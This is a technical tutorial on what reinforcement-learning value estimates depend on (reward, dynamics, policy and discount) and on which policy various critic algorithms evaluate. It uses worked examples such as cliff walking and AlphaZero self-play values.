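# What a Learned Value Estimate Mixes Together: Reward, Dynamics, Policy and Discount

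## What a value estimate is and what goes into it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to a high total of numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots and to fine-tune language models. Many of these programs contain a component, usually called the critic, that estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. Its output is a single number, the value estimate. The part that chooses the actions, where the two are separate, is usually called the actor.

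A value estimate is a single number for expected future reward. It depends on four things: which events earn reward, how the environment responds to actions, how the agent will act from here on, and how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Very different combinations of these can produce the same number, so you can't work out the combination from the number alone.

### The vocabulary

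The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment then moves to a next state *s'* and gives the agent a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The dynamics are the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

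The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Under a given policy, the agent may always take the same action in a state or may choose randomly among several.

Rewards arrive over time, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much a delayed reward counts. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a moment, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

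$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Under this convention, a reward on the next step counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends.

Randomness in the policy and the dynamics makes the return vary from run to run, so value functions describe its average. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes any action *a* in *s* and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. Since $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's choices, the advantages in a state average to zero when weighted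 by the policy's probabilities.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among its practical pitfalls. Reward is part of the task's definition, while value is a forecast of the reward that will follow over a stretch of play. In a chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, no position before the last carries any reward, but their values range from low in hopeless positions to high in winning ones.

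The four ingredients come from different places. The designer writes the reward function and picks the discount, and both have to reflect the desired behaviour, according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The environment supplies the dynamics. The policy changes throughout training. The common notation $V_\pi$ shows only the policy, which may add to the confusion. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a fuller symbol, $V_{r,k}^{\pi,\gamma}$, with *r* for the reward and *k* for the dynamics. It helps to read every bare *V* as if it had all four indices.

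### Two Bellman equations

A value is a sum over a possibly endless future, but it obeys a rule that looks only one step ahead. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For a fixed policy, this Bellman equation is

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking *a* in *s*. The whole bracket is $Q_\pi(s,a)$. From the inside outwards, the dynamics weight the possible next states, the discount shrinks what comes after, the reward adds what comes now, and the policy averages over the actions.

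The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from *s*. Its equation has a maximum where the average over actions stood:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big]$$

No $\pi$ appears here, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can write optimal values without reference to any policy. But $V^*$ still assumes the best possible behaviour for the given reward, dynamics and discount, at every step from now until the end. An agent that plays worse than that will, on average, collect less than $V^*$.

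With finitely many states, the fixed-policy equation is a set of ordinary linear equations, one per state. Stack the values in a vector $v$, and let the policy average the rewards and the dynamics:

$$r_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) R(s,a), \qquad P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The Bellman equation then becomes $v = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v$, and solving for $v$ gives

$$v = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$$

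with $I$ the identity matrix. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a unique solution exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1 or the policy is sure to reach an ending from every state.

Only the discount appears on its own in this formula. The reward enters through $r_\pi$. The policy enters through both $r_\pi$ and $P_\pi$, because it determines what the agent collects now and where it goes next. The dynamics enter through $P_\pi$, and also through $r_\pi$ when the reward depends on where an action leads. For example, if a robot earns a point only when its grasp succeeds, $R(s,a)$ is already an average over next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can always replace a reward that depends on the next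 state with one that does not, but the two are equivalent only for one particular set of dynamics.

The inverse matrix equals the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$. Its entry for a pair of states is the expected number of visits to the second state by an agent that starts in the first, with later visits discounted. A state's value is therefore the sum, over all states, of these discounted visits multiplied by the expected reward for each visit. Skalse and Abate use a version of this count, the occupancy measure, to split a policy's expected return into a part that does not depend on the reward and a part that is linear in it. Because of this linearity, doubling every reward doubles every value of a fixed policy, and one can solve the equation for $r_\pi$ if one knows the other quantities in it.

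### Five worlds worth 0.81

Five small worlds show how much information a single value can leave out. In each, the starting state has a value of 0.81, and the episode ends once the agent has received or missed the reward. The agent has only one available action in every world except the last.

- The small prize. The next step pays 0.81.
- The short corridor. The third step pays 1 and the steps before it pay nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, and 0.9² = 0.81.
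- The long corridor. The 22nd step pays 1 and the steps before it pay nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and 0.99²¹ is about 0.81.
- The icy step. The next step pays 1 if the agent reaches the far side, but the floor is slippery and the crossing succeeds only 81% of the time. A slip ends the episode with nothing.
- The two doors. One door pays 1 and the other pays nothing. The policy opens the paying door 81% of the time.

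In the three worlds that last a single step, no later state contributes to the value, so $P_\pi$ is zero and the matrix formula reduces to $v = r_\pi$. The entry in $r_\pi$ is 0.81 in all three, but it comes from the size of the reward in the small prize, the dynamics on the ice, and the policy at the doors. In the corridors, $r_\pi$ is zero at the start, so the starting state's value comes entirely through the inverse matrix. For the short corridor, the first row of that matrix is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and the rewards are 0, 0, 1, so the product is 0.81.

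When one ingredient changes and the others stay fixed, the starting state's value differs between the worlds. The table gives this value after each change.

| World | As described | Best policy | Discount 0.99 everywhere | Discount 0.9 everywhere | No slipping | Every step costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Short corridor | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
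| Long corridor | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Icy step | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two doors | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A better policy helps only at the two doors, because the agent has no decisions to make anywhere else. A discount factor closer to 1 raises the value of the short corridor to 0.98. A lower one sharply reduces the value of the long corridor, where a 21-step delay at a discount factor of 0.9 leaves about a ninth of the reward. Sanding the ice raises the value of the icy step. The value of the small prize changes only when the reward does.

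Changes to the reward have to be chosen more carefully. Doubling all the rewards would not separate the five worlds, because it would double all five values. A small penalty for each step lowers the value by 0.01 in the worlds that last one step and by almost 0.20 in the long corridor, so it does separate them. An experiment meant to tell such worlds apart has to use a change that affects their values differently.

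Watching the agent also helps, up to a point. In the small prize, every episode returns exactly 0.81. On the ice and at the doors, the return is 1 in about 81 runs out of 100 and 0 in the rest. In the corridors, the agent collects an undiscounted 1 every time, which is more than the critic's estimate. Telling the ice from the doors requires a record of the actions.

A Q-function would distinguish the ice from the doors in that last case. On the ice, the only action has a Q-value of 0.81 and an advantage of zero. At the doors, the two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and advantages of +0.19 and −0.81, which average to zero under the policy's probabilities of 81% and 19%. A state value can't show this difference because it averages over the actions.

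The doors also show that on-policy values add up across reward functions, while optimal values in general do not. Suppose one reward function gives 1 behind the left door, a second gives 1 behind the right door, and a third gives 1 behind either door. A policy that goes left 81% of the time has values of 0.81 and 0.19 under the first two, and its value under the third is their sum, 1. The optimal value is 1 under all three, because the best door is chosen separately for each reward function.

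### How a critic gets its numbers

When the dynamics are known and there are few states, one can compute values without learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure, called policy evaluation, which starts with an arbitrary guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each guess using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The update leaves only the true value function unchanged. If the guesses for the long corridor all start at zero, the first sweep corrects only the last state before the reward, the second corrects the state before that, and the starting state's value stays at zero until the 22nd sweep.

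Most tasks have far too many states for this, and their dynamics are unknown, so a critic has to learn from experience. The direct way is the Monte Carlo method, which lets the agent play to the end of the episode, adds up the discounted rewards, and moves the estimate for each visited state towards the return that followed it. This is sound but slow, and the returns are noisy because they accumulate randomness through to the end of the episode.

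Bootstrapping avoids the wait by training the critic on targets that contain its own estimate of the next state. The agent takes one step from *s*, collects a reward *r* and lands in *s'*. The training algorithm then makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the target, and the whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. If the step ended the episode, nothing follows it and the target is *r* alone.

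Murphy works through a case that matches the short corridor: three states in a row, a reward of 1 for stepping out of the last one towards the goal, a discount factor of 0.9, and estimates that all start at zero. The agent may also walk back towards a worthless exit, and it sometimes acts at random to explore. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate for moving forward from the last state rises to 1 in the first episode. In the second episode, the discounted estimate from the last state raises the middle state's estimate to 0.9, and in the third the first state's estimate reaches 0.81. After the agent has reached the goal twice, the estimate for the first state is therefore still zero, which reflects the progress of training more than it reflects the world.

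The form of the target determines which value the critic learns. Suppose one empty step, with a discount of 0.9, comes before the two doors. If the target uses the action the policy takes next, as in SARSA, the estimate for that step settles at 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. If it uses the highest Q-value available in the next state, as in Q-learning, the estimate settles at 0.9. The agent may behave identically during training in both cases, provided it keeps trying both doors, so a reader can't tell from that behaviour which value the critic has learned.

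In an actor-critic system, the actor also uses the TD error as feedback to improve its policy, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains. When the agent opens the door with the reward and the critic's estimate is 0.81, the TD error is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This is exactly the advantage of that action, so the actor raises the action's probability. The new policy's true value is higher than 0.81, so the critic must then update its estimate.

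Modern critics are neural networks, which don't store a separate value for each state. When training adjusts the weights to bring V(s) closer to its target, it also changes the estimates for other states, including those used to compute the next targets. With a table that has one entry per state, bootstrapping provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps visiting every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Neural networks lack this guarantee, and their estimates can grow without limit.

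### The order of the checks

Interpreting a trained critic's values starts with knowing which policy they assume. You can usually tell from the training target. A target that averages over the policy's own actions gives an on-policy value, while one that takes a maximum over actions gives an estimate of the optimal value. In the two-door example, the on-policy value is 0.81 and the optimal value is 1.

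A value estimate also depends on the discount factor and the rule for ending episodes, which together determine how far ahead rewards are counted and how much a distant reward contributes. For example, a reward of 1 that is 22 steps away can produce a value of 0.81 if the discount factor is 0.99, but not if it is 0.9.

The critic's estimate sums the rewards used in training, including any per-step penalty or bonus that the task's official score leaves out. The last column of the table shows how much a penalty of 0.01 per step can change an estimate.

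Measuring a critic's error requires knowing the policy, discount and reward its estimate assumes. The test is to run the policy many times, add up the discounted rewards from each run, and compare the average with the estimate. The environment supplies the dynamics, as long as it is the same one in which the critic trained. If someone tests a Q-learning critic with an exploring policy, or with the game's score in place of the training reward, the gap will combine the critic's error with the effect of using the wrong policy or reward, and there is no way to tell how much comes from each.

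The questions of what one can recover from the critic and what one may conclude from it come last, because mistakes in the earlier answers carry over and can grow. Skalse and Abate, who study how to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, found that even a mild error in the assumed discount or dynamics can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Even a value estimate that passes all these checks is a forecast of reward under stated conditions, not a desire.

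## Whose behaviour the estimate assumes

In a critic's training code, the line that computes the target determines which policy the value estimates describe. The target usually contains an estimate for a later state, which depends on what the agent does next. The rule that picks those next actions defines the policy the critic evaluates. This policy can differ from the one that gathered the data and from the one the agent runs after training.

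### Reading the target

SARSA's target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, uses the action $a'$ that the agent takes next. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time to explore, 10% of the targets use random actions too. The estimate therefore settles at the value of the current policy, including its exploration.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) usually train a state-value critic. There is no action in $V(s)$ to inspect, so you have to look at where the data comes from. Both algorithms collect a batch of play with the current policy, train on it and throw it away. The usual PPO target is

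$$V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{l-t}\,\delta_l$$

where $\delta_l$ is the TD error at step $l$ and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step target. With $\lambda = 1$ the critic's own estimates cancel out and leave the return of the episode. For any $\lambda$, the rewards and states come from the policy that played the batch, so the critic learns that policy's value.

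Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN, use $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ as the training target. The maximum assumes that the agent will always take the action with the highest estimate, which is called the greedy policy. While the estimates are still wrong, the greedy policy can be poor, and taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to bias the target upward. Once the estimates are correct, the greedy policy is optimal and the estimates are its values, whichever policy collected the data.

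With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, a program can't list every action and take the maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, built the algorithm TD3 for this case. Its actor is a network that outputs one action per state, trained towards actions the critic rates highly. The target is

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \bar Q_i\big(s', \bar\pi(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

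Here $\bar Q_1$, $\bar Q_2$ and $\bar\pi$ are slowly updated copies of two critics and the actor, and $\epsilon$ is a small random number clipped to a fixed range. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this noise gives nearby actions similar values. A TD3 critic therefore evaluates a slightly older, slightly noisier version of the actor that an engineer would deploy.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) has an actor that samples actions from a learned distribution. The critic's target averages the next state's Q-values over that distribution and adds a bonus for randomness, which concerns the rewards the critic counts. SAC trains on a replay buffer of transitions from earlier in training, yet it evaluates the current policy. According to *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026), this is possible because the current policy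 enters the one-step target only at the next state. A stored transition records what the environment did after action *a* in state *s*, and that record stays valid no matter who chose *a*, because $Q(s,a)$ takes the first action as given.

The same argument fails for a state value, because $V(s)$ also averages over the first action, and in old data an old policy chose that action. Kleuker and colleagues built a SAC variant with a separate V network trained on stored transitions, and they note that its training target ends up being the value of the policies that collected those transitions.

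### Targets between the average and the maximum

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, replaces the squared error with a lopsided one called the expectile loss:

$$L^{\tau}(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

The error *u* is the target minus the estimate. Positive errors get the weight $\tau$ and the others get $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are equal and the estimate is the mean of the targets. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate moves towards their maximum.

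The two doors from the previous section show what comes out in between. Suppose the agent in the dataset opened the door that pays 1 in 81% of cases. The estimate *m* settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$\tau \cdot 0.81\,(1-m) = (1-\tau)\cdot 0.19\, m$$

The estimate is 0.81 at $\tau = 0.5$, about 0.91 at 0.7 and about 0.97 at 0.9. An estimate of 0.97 is the exact value of a policy that opens the door with the reward 97% of the time. An expectile critic therefore evaluates a specific policy, the dataset's own policy with extra weight on its better actions, though nobody may ever have run it.

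This reading fails if the loss also covers randomness in the environment. On the icy step, where the only available action succeeds 81% of the time, the same arithmetic would give 0.97 at $\tau = 0.9$, although no policy can average more than 0.81. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) describes how IQL avoids this. IQL first fits a V network to an upper expectile of the Q-values over the dataset's actions, then trains Q on $r + \gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error. The squared error averages over the random transitions, so the estimate for the icy step stays at 0.81.

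### How old policies leak in

Many algorithms look more than one step ahead, because reward then reaches earlier states faster. An *n*-step Q-learning target is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_n,a)$$

If the sequence comes from a replay buffer, an older policy chose the actions after the first one, and the target includes their consequences. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that *n*-step Q-learning does not correct for this and that only its one-step case estimates optimal values.

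Take an empty step followed by the two doors, with a discount of 0.9, and let the buffer come from an early policy that opened each door half the time. The one-step target for the empty step is 0.9, the optimal value. The two-step target contains the reward that the early policy actually got, so it averages 0.45. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the shortfall as a formula. For each recorded action $a_i$ after the first, it adds

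$$\gamma^i\,\big[Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]$$

which is the discounted loss from taking the old action in place of the one the policy $\pi$ would now choose. Here the loss is 0.9 when the old agent opened the wrong door and zero otherwise, and its average is the missing 0.45.

For one popular method, Peng's Q(λ), we know exactly whose behaviour the estimate assumes. The method blends uncorrected targets of all lengths, with $\lambda$ controlling the weight on the longer ones. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a fixed data-collecting policy $\mu$ it converges to the Q-function of the best policy of the form $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\pi$. Such a policy follows $\mu$ with probability $\lambda$ at each step and chooses freely otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and the half-and-half policy above, it opens the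 paying door 60% of the time, and the empty step is worth 0.54. They also proved that the method reaches the optimal policy if $\mu$ slowly tracks the greedy policy, which is closer to how people train agents in practice than keeping $\mu$ fixed.

One correction, from *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016), adds to each recorded reward the expected Q-value under the evaluated policy in that state, minus the Q-value of the recorded action. If the Q-values are accurate, this adds 1 to a record of the wrong door and nothing to a record of the right door, so both targets become 0.9. With this correction, the value of the evaluated policy is a fixed point of the update whichever policy collected the data, although Kozuno and colleagues list convergence as guaranteed only for small $\lambda$.

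Engineers often skip the correction because the uncorrected version works. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) names two game-playing agents, Rainbow and R2D2, that use the uncorrected version, and describes the choice as accepting a less accurate end point in return for less noisy updates. Kleuker and colleagues did about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks and found that uncorrected multi-step targets from a replay buffer gave the best results on continuous control. A good score doesn't mean that the critic's estimates reflect only the current policy, though. How much older policies affect the estimates depends on the age of the data, and *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) points out that the oldest policy in a buffer gets older as the buffer grows, if the ratio of training to new experience stays fixed.

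| Algorithm | What the target uses after the first action | Policy evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | Q-value of the action the agent takes next | Current policy, exploration included |
| PPO, A2C | Rewards and V-estimates along fresh play | Current policy, random choices included |
| Q-learning, DQN | Highest Q-value in the next state | Greedy policy; optimal once the estimates are right |
| TD3 | Lower of two Q-values at the target actor's action plus noise | Slightly older, blurred copy of the actor |
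| SAC | Average Q-value over the actor's distribution, plus a randomness bonus | Current random policy |
| Implicit Q-learning | Upper expectile of Q over the dataset's actions | Dataset's policy, tilted towards its better actions |
| Uncorrected *n*-step Q-learning with replay | Recorded rewards, then the highest Q-value | *n* − 1 old actions, then one greedy action, repeatedly |

### Walking along the cliff

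Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, compare SARSA and Q-learning on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1, while a move onto the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting, and with both methods the agent picks a random action 10% of the time.

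The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, so the optimal value of the start is −13. Q-learning learns the values of this route, while SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

The square above the last cliff square, two moves from the goal, shows why. Its optimal value is −2. An agent that walks the edge while exploring acts at random one time in ten, and a quarter of those random actions point down, so it falls from this square with probability 2.5%. A fall costs 100 and then the whole trip again, which costs about 47 for such an agent. If its other random moves did no harm, the square would be worth

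$$0.975 \times (-2) + 0.025 \times (-147) \approx -5.6$$

The agent can step onto the cliff from eleven squares, including the start. The same calculation over all eleven gives a 24% chance of a fall on each attempt and a value of about −47 for the start.

Both algorithms learn from the falls that stepping down is very bad. In Q-learning this low value doesn't spread to neighbouring squares, because the maximum in their targets ignores bad actions. SARSA's target uses the action the agent actually takes, which is a step down one time in forty, so the low value spreads back along the edge. Going up then has a higher estimated value than going right, and the agent changes its route. If it goes by the top row, it needs 17 moves, and with the same rough count of falls the start is worth about −20.

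The Q-learning critic's estimate of −13 is the correct optimal value, but it is a bad forecast for the exploring agent, which collects roughly −47. An engineer who averages that agent's returns would find a gap of about 34 and might wrongly conclude that the critic overestimates. The gap disappears when exploration is switched off. Sutton and Barto add that both methods would approach the optimal policy if the exploration rate gradually fell to zero.

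The rate of exploration can even change which action a critic rates higher. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's online textbook, gives Q-values for a small world in which going up from one state leads towards a place where random moves are dangerous:

| Critic | Going right | Going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 |

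The rewards and the world are the same in every row. Only the agent's clumsiness changes, so the last row is not evidence that the designer penalised going up.

### When the policy has moved on

Every improvement in the actor puts the critic out of date, as in the two-door example. Until the critic catches up, its estimate of 0.81 is still accurate for the old policy, but not for the new one. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes this as a tracking problem, because each change in the actor moves both the critic's target and the states on which it trains.

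The usual way to keep the critic's estimate current as the policy changes is to update the critic faster than the actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the first convergence proof for actor-critic methods with function approximation, by Konda and Tsitsiklis, requires the critic's learning rate to be much larger than the actor's. TD3 updates its actor less often than its critics, typically once for every two critic updates, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A low training loss doesn't prove that the critic is up to date. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) explains that when the policy changes quickly, a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation for the policy at the critic's last update and still be far from satisfying it for the current policy.

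The lag can be large in language model training. To avoid waiting for the slowest responses, many systems let one group of processors generate text continuously while another updates the model, so the text comes from a version several updates old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard PPO target then drives the critic to the old version's value. Existing fixes for asynchronous training adjust the actor's update but not the critic's target.

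Zhao and colleagues also measured the problem. In each batch they estimated the expected reward under the old and current versions, and compared the critic's average prediction with the current version's. On a mathematics task with uncorrected PPO, the two expected rewards were 0.06 to 0.08 apart after step 170. The gap was largest near the start of a response, where most of the text is still to come and the versions can diverge most. On a search task, their corrected target brought the critic only modestly closer to the current version's value, with a gap of about 0.07 compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for the alternatives. Some of the remaining gap is probably ordinary estimation error.

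### States the policy never visits

A state has a well-defined value under a policy even if the policy never reaches it. That value is the average return from placing the agent in the state and letting it follow the policy from there. But the critic's estimate for such a state has much weaker support.

If the SARSA agent on the cliff grid has settled on the top row and its exploration is then turned off, it never visits the edge again. In a table, the values of the edge squares stay as the last visits left them, so they describe an agent that still made random moves and may have preferred another route. In a neural network, updates for other states also change the edge squares' values. Fujimoto and colleagues point out more generally that each update reduces the error only on its small batch of data, with no guarantee about errors elsewhere.

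A replay buffer widens the range of states and actions for which the estimates have some support in the data. *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective* (2021) proves that training brings the learned Q-function closer to the current policy's true Q-function, but only over the states and actions in the buffer. PPO has no replay buffer, so its critic trains only on states that recent policies visited.

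A critic will return an ordinary-looking value even for a hand-made input unlike anything it was trained on, such as a robot in a pose it never takes or a board position nobody would reach. The actor has had no training there either, so even a perfect estimate would describe what an untrained policy happens to do in that state. Q-functions are also unreliable for untried actions in familiar states, and a maximum in the target can pick one of those actions. IQL avoids this by evaluating only actions that appear in its dataset.

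### A critic whose policy changes by design

Omura and colleagues built a critic whose estimates begin near optimal values and end at on-policy values. They started from a trade-off between the Bellman optimality operator, which takes the maximum over actions, and the Bellman operator, which averages over the current policy.

The first comparison used a tabular actor-critic in a five-state environment, with the same actor update whether the critic's target took the maximum Q-value over next actions or the average under the current policy. The critic using the maximum reached the optimal values sooner. The one using the average was slower because an on-policy value can rise only after the policy has improved. Adding random noise to the Q-values inside the target, to imitate a neural network's errors, made the critic using the maximum settle above the optimal values but hardly changed the other.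 A weighted mix of the two targets, with the weight on the maximum falling steadily from 1 to 0, was fast and nearly unbiased.

For continuous actions they used the expectile loss, applied to actions sampled from the current policy, with

$$\tau(t) = \tau_{\text{init}} - (\tau_{\text{init}} - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where *t* is the training step and *T* the total number of steps. The initial $\tau$ was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the algorithm and the tasks. At the end $\tau$ is 0.5 and the loss is the ordinary squared error. They called the method annealed Q-learning and added it to TD3 and SAC without changing anything else.

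On ten simulated locomotion tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, annealing $\tau$ raised TD3's average after 3 million steps from 492.7 to 740.3 and SAC's from 657.9 to 746.1. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, it improved SAC in most cases and TD3 only slightly. The advantage over the best fixed setting, $\tau = 0.7$, was smaller, since that setting scored 730.7 and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the annealed version. Annealing more clearly reduced sensitivity to the choice of $\tau$. A fixed $\tau$ of 0.95 scored 364.9, while an annealed run starting from 0.95 scored 736.1. Part of the gain may come from exploration, since runs with a higher $\tau$ had more random policies early in training.

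The schedule for $\tau$ matters most when interpreting a critic. Suppose a SAC agent has a $\tau$ that starts at 0.9 and a frozen policy that opens the right door 81% of the time. A critic trained to convergence would value the doors at 0.97 at the start of the schedule, 0.91 halfway and 0.81 at the end. Omura and colleagues left out IQL's separate V network, so good luck also inflates the early estimates, and the estimate for the icy step would decline in the same way. They found that the gap between the estimates and the returns the agent collected was larger at higher $\tau$, and that by the end of annealing it was about as small as in plain SAC. You can't read $\tau$ off the saved weights, so a checkpoint from such a run can't be interpreted without its step number and the schedule.

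### Swapping the policy

When the training code is missing or mixes several kinds of target, comparing the estimates with average returns can also show which policy's returns the critic predicts. The comparison changes the policy and keeps everything else as it was in training. Each candidate policy plays from the same states. The candidates are usually the current actor with and without its randomness, the greedy policy of the Q-function, and a few older checkpoints. For a Q-function, each run starts with the action being evaluated, and the policy chooses every later action. The cliff grid shows what the comparison would look like from the start square, using the rough figures above.

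| Policy run | Average return | Critic that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Edge route, no random moves | −13 | Q-learning |
| Edge route, 10% random moves | about −47 | Neither |
| Top row, no random moves | −17 | Neither |
| Top row, 10% random moves | about −20 | SARSA |

The test needs states where the candidate policies' returns differ. On the top row's last square before the descent, all four policies do about equally well, so the test can't distinguish them there. It also needs many states, because a critic with a constant error can match the wrong policy at one of them by accident. If the estimates differ from one candidate's returns by a steady amount across the states, that candidate is probably the right one and the difference is error. Estimates that fall between two candidates' returns suggest an expectile loss or old data in multi-step targets.

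Optimal values are harder to confirm because testing them directly requires already having the optimal policy. The greedy policy can be run instead, but its expected return can't exceed the optimum. If a Q-learning critic predicts a higher return than its greedy policy gets on average, this comparison alone can't show whether the policy is suboptimal, the estimate is too high, or both.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran this test on DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improves on, using only the current policy. They compared DDPG's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes under that policy and found a clear overestimate. They needed only one policy because the critic's training target was meant to evaluate the current policy, or a slowly updated copy of it. Zhao and colleagues had to test both the old and the current policy because they were asking which one's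 value the critic had learned. In a two-player game, the return depends on the opponent's moves as much as the agent's, so the test also has to vary the opponent's policy.

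## Opponents and rules in the evaluations of game engines

From one player's point of view, the opponent in a two-player game is part of the environment. The player's next position depends on the opponent's reply, so the opponent's policy is part of the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A game program's value estimate therefore assumes a policy for each player. We can write it as $V^{\pi,\mu}(s)$, the expected result when the program plays by $\pi$ and the opponent by $\mu$.

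Many of the strongest programs learn by self-play, which sets $\mu = \pi$. Their value estimates forecast results when both sides play like the program, not against other opponents.

### What AlphaZero learns to predict

Many later engines are modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value *v* between −1 and 1. During training the program plays both sides. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of a tree search, then picks a move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that went through it. It also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

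When a game ends, the rules give a result *z* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces $(z - v)^2$ for the positions in the game, where *v* is the value estimate. The target *z* is a Monte Carlo return, without bootstrapping or discounting. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, point out that AlphaZero doesn't play the fastest winning sequence because there is no discount. You can't tell from a value of +0.95 whether the win is five moves away or eighty.

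Minimizing this squared error moves *v* toward the average result of the self-play games that reach a position, so *v* is an on-policy value. With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an optimal value could only be +1, 0 or −1, and an intermediate value such as +0.20 can arise only because the players are imperfect.

In Tomašev and colleagues' results for ordinary chess, the value of the starting position depends on how the players choose their moves. White scored 54.1% in self-play games at the end of training, 51.8% in games at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move. On a scale from −1 to 1, these scores give the starting position a value of about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The rules and the reward are the same in all three settings, but the players search more and make fewer random moves from the first setting to the last.

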